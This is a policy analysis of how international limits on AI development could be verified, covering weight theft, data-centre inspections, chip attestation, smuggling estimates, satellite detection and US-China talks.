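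Somebody who copies a trained model does not need to do the training run. A model's weights are the numbers that make it up, and anybody who has the file can copy it. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. Baker and colleagues cite a price of $90 for a two-terabyte drive, which would hold 14 copies. The largest models take up more space, but a thief would still not need a data centre to store one. Copying also leaves the original file in place, whereas stealing a kilogram of plutonium leaves the owner with a kilogram less, a loss that inspectors can notice.

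A state with stolen weights still needs chips to run the model, so controls on chips would limit how many copies it could run at once. But the state could modify the model with very little computing power. One of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would limit further training of existing models to 10^23 FLOP. On the assumptions above, 29 chips could exceed that limit in a little over 100 days. Scher and Thiergart therefore include protecting weights against theft in the work that must begin early.

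In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The new model can pick up some of the stronger model's abilities for much less than it cost to develop them. The developer can collect the outputs by posing as an ordinary customer, without stealing the weights. Ansari lists distillation among the ways to get around compute thresholds. Willison quotes a 2026 statement of Anthropic's position that called for "a crack down on industrial-scale distillation operations". Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping competitors from learning from its models, but distillation is still a problem for a verifier, because the second training run could stay below the compute cap.

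Inspectors could look for distillation in declared runs by asking where the training data came from. Companies could also watch for customers who collect outputs on a suspicious scale. Neither method would reveal an undeclared run that used outputs gathered through many small accounts.

Baker and colleagues accept that no agreement could keep a particular AI ability out of reach indefinitely. They think verification could instead cover the most advanced models, giving governments time to prepare defences before others can build something similar. If governments needed more time, they could limit chip production and perhaps also the expensive experiments developers use to find more efficient methods. To verify limits on those experiments, inspectors would need to see some of the work that AI companies guard most closely.

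## Could a state refuse inspections of its data centres?

In 1993 North Korea refused to let inspectors into the suspected waste sites at Yongbyon. Its main objections were that the sites were military, that the IAEA was relying on American intelligence, and that the inspectors were biased. A government could raise the same objections to inspections of a data centre, and in some respects it would have a better case.

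### The 1993 objections applied to a data centre

At the military building in Yongbyon, the IAEA was interested only in the space under the floor, but in a data centre, forbidden and permitted work may run on the same chips. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that one cluster may serve ordinary research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. Inspectors who checked how its chips were connected and how busy they were could learn how quickly the state can mobilise computing power. A company would also worry about theft of its model weights.

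This objection is strong when inspectors would read what is on the chips, but weak when they would only count them. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, argues that an inspector without instruments would see little beyond the building's layout, equipment and cabling, which are what the inspector came to check. It notes that inspections more sensitive than these worked under the 1987 treaty banning American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari recount in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for 13 years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah.

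States would also raise the objection about foreign intelligence again, because an AI inspectorate would probably need tips from national agencies, as the IAEA does. Daley adds that even harmless-looking summaries of chip use could reveal when a laboratory runs its experiments if a rival combined them with satellite images, power data and hiring records. The rival could also store the summaries and analyse them later with better AI, so a state would have to consider what others might eventually infer from its records.

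Data centre inspectors would also face accusations of commercial bias. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, international nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. A company could reasonably fear that an inspector who had seen its methods would soon leave to work for a competitor.

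### Checking work without seeing it

Researchers have proposed several ways to check a data centre's work without showing it to inspectors. These methods rely on a hash, a short string of characters computed from a file. Even a tiny change produces a different hash, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the hash to the file. A state can therefore hand over the hash now and the file later, and inspectors can confirm that the file has not changed.

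| Method | What the inspector learns | What stays hidden | What must be trusted | Maturity in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip attestation | Which chip ran which code on which data, identified by hashes | The code, data and weights | The chip's design, manufacture and secret key | On sale, but doubtful against a determined state |
| Recording network traffic | Hashes of the data that entered or left | The contents, and any work that stayed inside | Physical checks that there is no other way out | A design with a small software simulation |
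| Re-running a sample of work | Whether the sample matches the declaration and obeys the rules | The data and weights, and the verifier's test questions | The data centre where the re-run takes place | Small confidential tests have worked; the shared data centre is still a proposal |

**Chip attestation** starts with a secret key that the manufacturer builds into each chip. After each job, the chip's approved system software uses this key to sign a statement containing hashes of the code, the input data and the result. The inspector checks the signature with a matching public key, which can confirm signatures but not create them.

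A true statement about one job does not rule out other jobs that the state never reported. Baker and colleagues outline system software that would stop a chip from skipping or deleting statements, but engineers would have to make that software impossible to switch off. Every few seconds, the verifier could also send each chip a challenge that it can answer only with its own secret key. If somebody disconnected a chip to tamper with it, the answers would stop.

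Trusting the chip itself is the harder problem. Advanced chips contain tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and the known ways of examining them fully destroy them. Destroying a few dozen would not prove that the others were identical. An inspector from the United States or China might therefore have to trust a chip from the other country. Nvidia also did not design the confidential computing on its Hopper chips to resist sophisticated physical attacks, and an inspected state would have the chips in its own building.

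**Recording network traffic** does not require a chip that both sides trust. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes a design in which every cable between the data centre and the outside world passes through a recording device. A processor that the verifier trusts computes hashes of the traffic and sends them out through an optical fibre. A splitter with no electronics divides the light and gives the state an identical copy, so the state can confirm that only hashes are leaving. The state keeps the original data in case the verifier asks to check it.

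The device also has to prevent secret messages in the technical details that accompany the data. Network equipment normally chooses some of these details at random, and anyone who controlled the choices could use them to encode a message. In this design, each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two. Neither side can control the result, and both can check that the device used it.

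A recorder at the boundary cannot show what happens inside. A state could secretly train a model and use it there, sending out only small amounts of information. It might also get the whole model out by hiding data in the slight variation in AI outputs between runs. The paper estimates that, in the worst case, a data centre with 200,000 chips could leak a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making the computations exactly repeatable would largely prevent such leaks. In April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek released software designed to achieve this repeatability for a leading model with little loss of speed.

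**Re-running a sample** is the step that tests whether the work was allowed. The Oxford report proposes a separate data centre, preferably in a neutral country, which both sides would inspect and guard. The check would work as follows:

1. The state does its own work, hands over the hashes and keeps the data.
2. The verifier chooses a sample of the work.
3. The state sends the encrypted data for that sample to the neutral data centre, where computers confirm that it matches the hashes.
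4. The computers repeat the work and run the verifier's tests on it, using programs that both sides have reviewed.
5. Only the verdict comes out, and the computers delete the data.

Suppose a state lists false jobs to account for chips that were doing something else. If a fraction p of the listed jobs is false, and every false job fails when re-run, the chance that k random checks find at least one is:

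1 − (1 − p)^k

If one job in 1,000 were false, 3,200 checks would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false job. If one in 10,000 were false, the chance would be 27 percent. But if all jobs were the same size, that lower rate would equal the work of only 100 chips in a data centre with a million. At the speed assumed earlier, 100 chips could complete about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP in 100 days, less than the lowest strict cap in the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared. The number of checks needed does not depend on the size of the data centre, so this method suits large sites.

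Scher and Thiergart call computing infrastructure that both sides trust "a tall order". According to the Oxford report, construction of such a site could start immediately, but no publicly known method would reliably secure it against the most capable states. The verifier would also want to repeat the work on the same type of chip that the state used, but the verifier may not trust that type. Baker and colleagues cite an expert's estimate that imitating an AI chip in software costs roughly 10,000 times as much as using the chip.

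Re-running also works poorly for AI systems that use the internet during a task, because a website may have changed by the time the verifier repeats the work. The internet connection gives the system a way to send data out, too. This would leave a serious gap in any limit on AI-run research, since AI agents routinely use outside tools.

### Managed access

Inspectors could start visiting data centres without any of this technology. Ansari rates physical inspection as deployable now, but it takes a lot of labour and cannot monitor a site continuously. Inspectors could examine each of the world's millions of AI chips once, then return for random checks and repairs. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) treat inspections as a good way to establish a data centre's size, but they think detecting a forbidden training run would probably also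 require chips that keep activity logs.

Under managed access, a state admits inspectors to a sensitive site but limits what they can see. Nuclear inspectors have accepted covers over equipment and measured the outside of objects they could not look into. In a data centre, inspectors might count the chips and trace the cables with the screens off. Daley argues that the inspected state should be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on, rather than rely on a promise to ignore secrets. Daley admits that it is still conjecture whether this is possible with a hostile state.

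Some disputes might need human judgement. The Oxford report suggests that an assessor could examine the disputed data inside the neutral data centre and send out only a yes or no answer. The assessor would still remember the data, so the state might insist that they not work for AI companies for several years. In an extreme case, it might want the assessor to live in isolation, which the report describes as unworkable in most situations.

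Military data centres raise a further problem, because their location may itself be secret. The report proposes housing them in shipping containers. Both sides would inspect a container at a joint facility, and the state could then move it anywhere. Chips and sensors would keep signalling that nobody had opened it, and if the signals stopped for too long, the state would have to bring it back. The idea is speculative. The state would also have to return the container to replace broken chips, and the sensor readings might reveal where it was.

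### Inspection quotas and the 1963 test ban

A quota limits how many inspections a state must accept each year. It would partly answer North Korea's complaint that one military inspection would lead to another, but the parties would have to agree on a number. In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit some sites. Daley recounts that Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, while the United States wanted seven.

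Suppose there were 20 unexplained tremors a year, one of them a secret test, and nothing to suggest which. Three inspections would have a 15 percent chance of reaching the right site, and seven a 35 percent chance. Seismologists cannot determine whether a 35 percent risk of getting caught is enough to deter a government. Daley likewise describes both numbers as political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. The two sides also disagreed about other matters, including how inspections would work. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that would have needed inspections.

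Governments negotiating an AI agreement would similarly argue over how small a hidden training run inspectors must be able to detect, and how quickly. Daley expects a cycle in which states that fear spying restrict access, the restrictions leave more doubt about compliance, and domestic opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand more intrusive inspections.

### Challenge inspections and automatic triggers

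In a challenge inspection, one member of a treaty demands that inspectors visit a site in another member state. The Chemical Weapons Convention has given its members this right since 1997, but none has used it. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that states generally avoid challenging a violator that has a great power as its patron. This is a plausible reason for the reluctance, but probably not the only one. An accuser may have to reveal how its intelligence agencies work, and it loses credibility if inspectors find nothing, as the American visitors did at Kumchang-ri.

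Andersson Sundén and colleagues want verification that does not depend on anyone making an accusation. Their proposal, published by Uppsala University in June 2026, draws on a database of 99 verification mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties. In treaties between two states, the parties nearly always inspect each other. Treaties with many members use international inspectors about ten times as often, and those inspectors use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as national inspectors do.

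The paper therefore proposes a new international inspectorate for AI, with a network to continuously monitor power grids, chip exports and the use of cloud services. Inspectors would make routine visits to the most important data centres and could go elsewhere when a state asked them to. Unusual computing activity would also trigger an inspection automatically.

Automatic triggers would help most when the suspect was a great power or its ally, because smaller states would hesitate to accuse it. But the proposal does not yet set a threshold for how unusual the activity would have to be, and a low one would produce many false alarms. Automatic triggers also would not have solved the problem in 1993. The IAEA requested the special inspection itself, without waiting for a state to make a formal accusation, and North Korea still refused.

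### What a refusal would prove

How much a refusal proves depends on how often honest states refuse. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a state is cheating. A cheating state would refuse an inspection 90 percent of the time, and an honest one would refuse 30 percent of the time to protect its secrets. If the state refuses, the chance that it is cheating is:

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 0.25

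If inspectors could do their work without seeing secrets, an honest state would have less reason to refuse. If it refused only 5 percent of the time, the result would be:

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 0.67

These numbers are invented, but they show that better protection for secrets would make a refusal more suspicious.

The IAEA's samples had contradicted North Korea's declaration before the agency asked for access, so the refusal was not its only evidence. The closest equivalent for an AI inspectorate would be a hash with no matching file. The hash would come from the state's own data centre, so the state could not dismiss it as foreign intelligence. A lost or damaged file could explain one such case, but hardly a long series. A declared job that gave a different result when repeated would also be strong evidence, provided the work was exactly repeatable. The absence of chips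 that inspectors had counted earlier would be strong evidence too. Unexpectedly high power use would be weaker evidence, since it has many innocent explanations.

A missing file, like the plutonium samples, would show that something was wrong with the declaration but not what had happened. The chips might have trained a forbidden model or done something trivial. A hash also exists only if the equipment was already running, so a state that refused to install the equipment would never produce this evidence.

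Baker and colleagues list steps that a verifier could take when the evidence is ambiguous, such as asking for an explanation, checking more samples from the suspicious site, or using more intrusive methods than the agreement normally allows. In an extreme case, the verifier could demand that the state switch off some or all of its data centres during the investigation, which would be expensive but would stop any violation on known chips. In 1994, by contrast, North Korea emptied its reactor while the IAEA was still negotiating over how to preserve the evidence.

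The Oxford report also describes equipment that would use keys from both sides to encrypt every model leaving a data centre. The state could not use the model elsewhere until the verifier released its key. This would give inspectors leverage that the IAEA never had over North Korea's plutonium, but a hostile verifier could withhold the key without good reason. A state that left the agreement could also train the model again on the chips it still had.

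If these methods worked, they would remove much of the conflict between inspection and secrecy at declared data centres. A state would have a weaker case for refusing checks on the grounds that inspectors might steal its model weights or military secrets. But the methods would not help when the secret was the violation itself, as it may have been when North Korea refused to allow swipe samples at its reprocessing plant. They also could not make a state install the equipment or keep it connected. If a state unplugged it, much as North Korea cut the IAEA's seals in 2002, the verifier could know within seconds, but the state would still control the chips.

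## Could a state hide AI chips or a data centre?

Attestation, network recorders and repeated sampling of the chips' work only help with chips that inspectors have found. A state might leave other chips out of its declaration, as North Korea left out its centrifuges. A single data centre big enough for the largest training runs would be hard to hide. But smuggling has already left several hundred thousand chips without reliable records, and a few hundred would be enough to exceed the strictest limits that researchers have proposed.

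### The starting inventory

The IAEA could not establish how much plutonium North Korea had made before 1992. AI inspectors would face a similar problem with chips that companies had sold, resold or smuggled before inspections began, but they would have better production records. North Korea made its own plutonium and held the only records of how much. Most AI chips come from a few companies outside the country that uses them, and those companies know how many they made. Inspectors could subtract the chips they found from total production and look for the rest.

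Chips differ so much in speed that analysts usually measure stocks in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, calculates these in its *AI Chip Sales* database by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the figure for Nvidia's H100. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips therefore count as about 2.3 million H100s.

The world total below is from Epoch AI, as cited in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which also estimates the computing power available to China. The figure for chips that Chinese companies own comes from a press report on Epoch AI's work, quoted in the newsletter post *Weekly*. The smuggling estimate is from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), and the production figures are from a later Epoch AI study of Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips.

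| | H100-equivalents | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| World stock from leading designers | 20 million | Not stated |
| Owned by Chinese companies at the end of 2025, without smuggled or offshore chips | 1.16 million | Not stated |
| Smuggled into China by the end of 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| Available to China, including chips rented abroad | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |
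| Huawei's production in 2026 | 880,000 | Not stated |
| Nvidia's production in 2026 | 23 million | Not stated |

The smuggled chips and those that Chinese companies acquired legally total between 1.45 and 2.76 million. Smuggled chips make up 20 percent of the lower total and 58 percent of the higher one. Inspectors arriving in China would therefore not know whether to expect a modest black market or one larger than the legal trade.

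Customs records offer a partial check. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that about 10 percent of the AI compute produced since 2022 ended up in China, including chips made there. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* found that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips. Adding the median smuggling estimate would raise that to 8 or 9 percent, so the two methods roughly agree. 何 (2026), a Taiwanese journalist, explains in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that the customs method works because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan. China's share is about 18 percent by number of chips, because it relies more on weaker models. Inspectors would therefore have to record each chip's model as well as the number of chips.

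The baseline is also growing quickly. Nvidia is due to produce 5.9 million chips in 2026, more than the earlier stock in the table. Many chips are in transit at any moment, since installation can take months after delivery. If each chip took two months to reach a working data centre, about a million would be in transit on the day of the inventory.

### What a one percent gap would mean

Suppose inspectors traced 99 percent of a world stock of 20 million H100-equivalents. The missing 1 percent would be 200,000. A run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 29,000 such chips for 100 days, so the number of runs they could complete in that time is:

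200,000 / 29,000 ≈ 7

With Nvidia's 2026 production added, a 1 percent gap would be about 430,000 chips, enough for nearly 15 runs.

The gap matters more if the agreement sets a lower limit on the computation allowed in a run. If it banned runs above 10^24 FLOP, 200,000 missing chips could carry out nearly 700 forbidden runs in 100 days, with about 290 chips on each. If the limit were 10^27 FLOP, all the missing chips would have to work together for almost five months to exceed it once.

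Even 1 percent would be a demanding standard. Most of Epoch's sales estimates span about a factor of two. Inspectors with access to manufacturers' records could do much better, because Epoch has to work from company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports. But they would still have to account for chips in transit and broken chips. Without the remains or proof of destruction, they could not tell a scrapped chip from a missing one.

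### Chips that have already disappeared

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and the smuggling that followed is evidence of how chips disappear from records. Epoch estimated the scale of the smuggling in two ways. It added up reported cases of chips leaving legal supply chains and adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases, which gave a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents. It also multiplied the estimated number of sellers in China by the volume each probably handled, which gave a median of about 700,000.

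The publicly alleged cases of chip diversion, most of them not yet proven in court, add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for about 90% of that. In one, US prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. In the other, Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. An AI inspectorate would compare counts in the same way, but the comparison did not show where the other 50,000 were, and Epoch allowed that none may have gone to China.

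Epoch estimated total smuggling from known cases by assuming what share of smuggling is detected. Its median assumption is about 25 percent, with a lower limit of 10 percent. The study gives both 60 and 80 percent as the upper limit. Epoch based these assumptions partly on detection rates of 25 percent for tax evasion and 33 percent for corporate fraud. The estimate depends heavily on the rate chosen. For example, 100,000 detected chips would imply a total of 1 million at a 10 percent detection rate but 125,000 at 80 percent.

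This figure does not give the odds of finding a hidden data centre, and it may be too high for chips that a government is hiding. Selling smuggled chips is legal inside China, so dealers advertise, and American reporters were able to interview dozens of them. A state programme would not need to advertise. But Epoch points out that investigators who catch a repeat smuggler can often uncover earlier shipments. The same could happen with a supplier to a secret data centre.

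The American think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Epoch's median estimate for that year is 169,000. The two estimates support each other less than independent ones would, because Epoch borrowed much of its resale method from the CNAS researchers.

Trade statistics are more independent. Juniewicz reports in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents.

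In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) describe a much larger mismatch, with China reporting 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending. Some of the gap arises because China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it ships them. The category also includes ordinary servers. Prices are better evidence. Trade figures for Indonesia and Malaysia imply an average of $350,000 to $450,000 per server, which Nanos and colleagues think only AI servers could explain. They conclude that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. At 1.4 kilowatts each, that would be about a million chips, or fewer if many were newer models that draw more power. Their firm sells the detailed data, so outsiders can check only part of the estimate.

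In November 2026 the United States began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also covers data centres that rent significant computing power to Chinese companies. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export control office, said the aim was to prevent companies from using remote access to get around existing restrictions. Rented chips would also complicate an AI baseline, because inspectors could count them on site but would need the operator's customer records to learn which country was using them.

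### What each kind of evidence can show

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Makers' records | How many chips exist and who first bought them | Where they went after resale |
| Customs records | Shipments between countries, and mismatches in the figures | Chips that never cross a border |
| Satellite images | New buildings, cooling equipment and signs of operation | Small sites, and what the chips are doing |
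| Electricity records | Large new loads | What the electricity is for |
| Intelligence and whistleblowers | A site's purpose and who controls it | Whether the source is right, and sites no source knows about |

Satellite images can provide clues about what a data centre holds and whether it is running. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied three groups of nearly identical three-storey buildings on a Huawei campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. The northern group had far fewer cooling towers than the others, so it probably did not hold powerful AI chips. Cottier and Bye used the type, size and number of cooling units on four other buildings to estimate that those buildings could supply 286 megawatts to computing equipment. Water vapour above a tower and coloured smears where fans were turning suggested that some of the buildings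 were already running.

Cottier and Bye then used Huawei's sales figures to work out which chips were probably inside. They estimated that the three working buildings held 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. The top is almost four times the bottom, so images are a poor way to count chips. But even 36,000 would be enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, and a verifier may only need to know that a site is large enough to justify an inspection.

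The images also showed construction well before any building was working. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* dates the first land clearing to October 2023 and the first working building to June 2025, 20 months later. Buildings there took about two years on average from the start of the outer shell to roughly full operation.

Analysts did much worse with the centrifuge hall at Yongbyon, a large building they could see but whose new purpose they did not know. Centrifuges use little power for their floor area. A data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat is often on the roof. This is why Cottier and Bye could tell apart buildings that otherwise looked alike.

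Horinger was an easy case, however, because analysts knew where to look and whose chips they were looking for. Huawei had published documents about its equipment there, and the local government had announced the completion of a building. Analysts also can't tell from cooling towers whether chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. To find that out, inspectors would have to get inside or obtain reliable records of what the chips were doing.

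Most of the world's AI chips are also outside the best-known sites. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports Epoch's figures for July 2026, when more than 60 very large data centres had capacity equal to about 12 million H100s, or roughly 27 percent of the compute in use worldwide. The comparison is rough because it includes sites under construction, but it implies that about 32 million H100-equivalents were elsewhere. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* also says that its map of large sites covers a minority of the world's AI compute.

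At 5,000 per site, those 32 million would fill 6,400 sites. Even if analysts wrongly flagged only 1 percent of the innocent sites, they would raise about 64 false alarms, too many for inspectors to negotiate access site by site.

### MIRI's draft agreement

Some researchers think that inspectors could combine these sources well enough to enforce a halt. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft from MIRI, propose a coalition led by the United States and China. It would stop progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The draft suggests these limits:

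| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training above 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden |
| Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Requires approval and monitoring |
| Training below 10^22 FLOP | Free |
| Clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents | Allowed only in monitored facilities |

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second each, the time they would need for a run at the upper limit is:

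10^24 / (16 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 1.56 × 10^8 seconds, or about five years

They would reach the lower limit in 18 days. An unmonitored cluster could therefore do some training without the required approval, but would take years to reach the level that is banned outright.

Scher and colleagues insist on finding chips that already exist. They argue that even if new production soon dwarfs the old stock, that stock could still include a dangerous number of chips. They also reject voluntary registration, because some owners would refuse and China and the United States would each suspect the other of holding chips back.

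They argue that secret projects would stay too small, partly because the most advanced AI development needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips, using supply records, mandatory reporting, power monitoring, challenge inspections and whistleblowers. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory, so a secret project could not easily add to its stock. If other states discovered a project, they could impose sanctions or ultimately disrupt it.

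This argument is convincing for very large projects. Together, all the chips in Epoch's median smuggling estimate could complete a run of about 2 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, more than 2,000 times the draft's limit. But they would need over 900 megawatts, about five times as much as the computing equipment now running at Horinger uses.

The argument is less convincing for smaller data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten put the threshold for reliable satellite detection at 10 megawatts, which corresponds to about 7,000 chips. In 100 days, those chips could complete a training run of 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, 25 times the draft's limit. Satellites alone could not enforce that limit, so inspectors would rely heavily on chip tracing and human sources. Scher and colleagues favour conservative limits because nobody can reliably predict when dangerous abilities will appear. A modest breach might therefore do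 no harm, but nobody could be sure.

### Falling compute needs

The draft acknowledges that better methods could undo its chip limits. It cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. That would be a 27-fold fall in three years, so work that once took 16 chips five years would take them 67 days. One invention, the transformer design used in today's language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. Scher and colleagues conclude that at this rate any verification system short of a draconian one would last only a few years, because ordinary consumer computers would eventually be powerful enough.

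They therefore propose restricting the research too. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, few enough to cover with interviews, whistleblower programmes and intelligence work. Inspectors would also check that monitored training runs used only approved methods, since a new technique would be evidence of forbidden research.

That check would catch a state that used new methods on declared chips, but not one that used them only on hidden chips. So the argument that secret projects would stay too small depends on the research ban, which would be harder to verify than the limits on chips because a research group can test some ideas with little equipment and no conspicuous building.

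Hidden chips could also run existing models. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that controls on training would not be enough once a model could do much of AI research. They described this as a future concern in 2025, but Amodei says AI models now write most of the code at major AI companies.

### Training spread over several sites

A state that divided a training run among several sites would make each one less conspicuous but give inspectors more places to find. If inspectors have a chance q of finding any one site, and each find is independent of the others, their chance of finding at least one of n sites is:

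1 − (1 − q)^n

If inspectors have a 20 percent chance of finding each of six sites, they have a 74 percent chance of finding at least one. If the smaller size of the sites cut the chance to 5 percent each, the chance of finding at least one would be 26 percent. These percentages are invented, and the real chance depends on how quickly detection gets harder as sites shrink. Inspectors who found one site might also be able to trace the others through shared suppliers, staff or data connections.

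Sites that train one model together have to exchange data, which can slow the work. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a vendor's article, repeats a claim that a Chinese network linking 40 cities achieves 98 percent of the efficiency of a single data centre. This is weak evidence about training because the claim is about efficiency in general, and it concerns a network that China announced openly. If the claim held for large training runs, inspectors could not assume that a forbidden run needed one large site.

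### Chips that a state makes itself

Chip makers' records are an independent check only when the inspected state does not control the maker. Huawei made about 800,000 AI chips in 2025, and Epoch expects it to make 1.5 million in 2026. Their combined computing power is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's output, which leaves China far behind commercially. But a verifier would care about the absolute number. If 1 percent of Huawei's 2026 output went missing, those chips would be equivalent to 8,800 H100s and could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 11 months.

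Inspectors might check Huawei's production figures against its supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that most leading AI chips use. Epoch considers this supply the main limit on Huawei's output. But it estimates that half of the 1.5 million chips use a slower memory that is easier to obtain, another 510,000 depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled, and only about 240,000 use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Inspectors who estimated chip numbers from memory supply would therefore be relying on a second uncertain baseline.

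Processor production is a weaker constraint than memory. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* calculates that if the Chinese manufacturer SMIC devoted all its advanced capacity to Huawei's AI processors, it could make tens of millions a year. This is compatible with Epoch's much lower forecast, because a processor is of little use without memory. Epoch expects Nvidia's advantage in usable high-bandwidth memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese production grows, so the memory constraint will weaken.

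Inspectors could count processors and memory during assembly if they had access to the factories. Without access, other governments would have to estimate production from factory capacity, imports and dismantled chips, much as analysts estimated North Korea's plutonium from how long its reactor had run.

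## In what order should limits, inspections and benefits come?

Inspectors could count AI chips long before they could check what the chips were doing. *Verification for International AI Governance* finds that states could verify some agreements with existing hardware, while others would need major investment first. Governments would have to choose between limiting AI before they can verify each other's compliance and waiting until they can. They would also have to agree on when each side receives its benefits. A dispute over this stopped the talks with North Korea in 2008.

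### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have not reached that stage. China announced a dialogue on AI safety as a result of President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, but Washington issued no matching statement at first, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that each country alert the other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the proposal left out chip export controls.

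Later that week, during President Xi's visit to Washington, both governments announced the dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. As in the Leap Day deal of 2012, they issued separate texts. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both, and they nearly match, but the American text refers to "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI, and the Chinese text to AI. The difference may be harmless, but the two presidents discussed superintelligence in Shenzhen on 19 November without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither side had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

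After Shenzhen, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). Neither government has announced a limit on training or a right to inspect the other's data centres. Bessent expected them to exchange methods for testing models before release (ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). These methods could help each country test its own models, but would not show it what the other was building.

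### Proposals to slow down

*Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 letter from AI company employees, says that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. It asks for tools to control the pace but does not propose any particular form of inspection. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has since recommended that the United States use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes three approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, but says that they vary in maturity and need more testing.

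Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a more definite proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He asked every leading company to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, much as regulators place supervisors inside some banks. He called this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined American legislation that would add required risk assessments, outside testing and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. One limit would require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one.

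Embedded evaluators could check whether American companies kept to the 60-to-90-day wait, but the legislation would give nobody the same access in China. Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping export controls, and acknowledges that compliance would be hard to verify. The November essay calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that Amodei said in December he would support a pause that included a verifiable global freeze with China. A pause would therefore depend on verification abroad, while American companies could keep to the wait without it.

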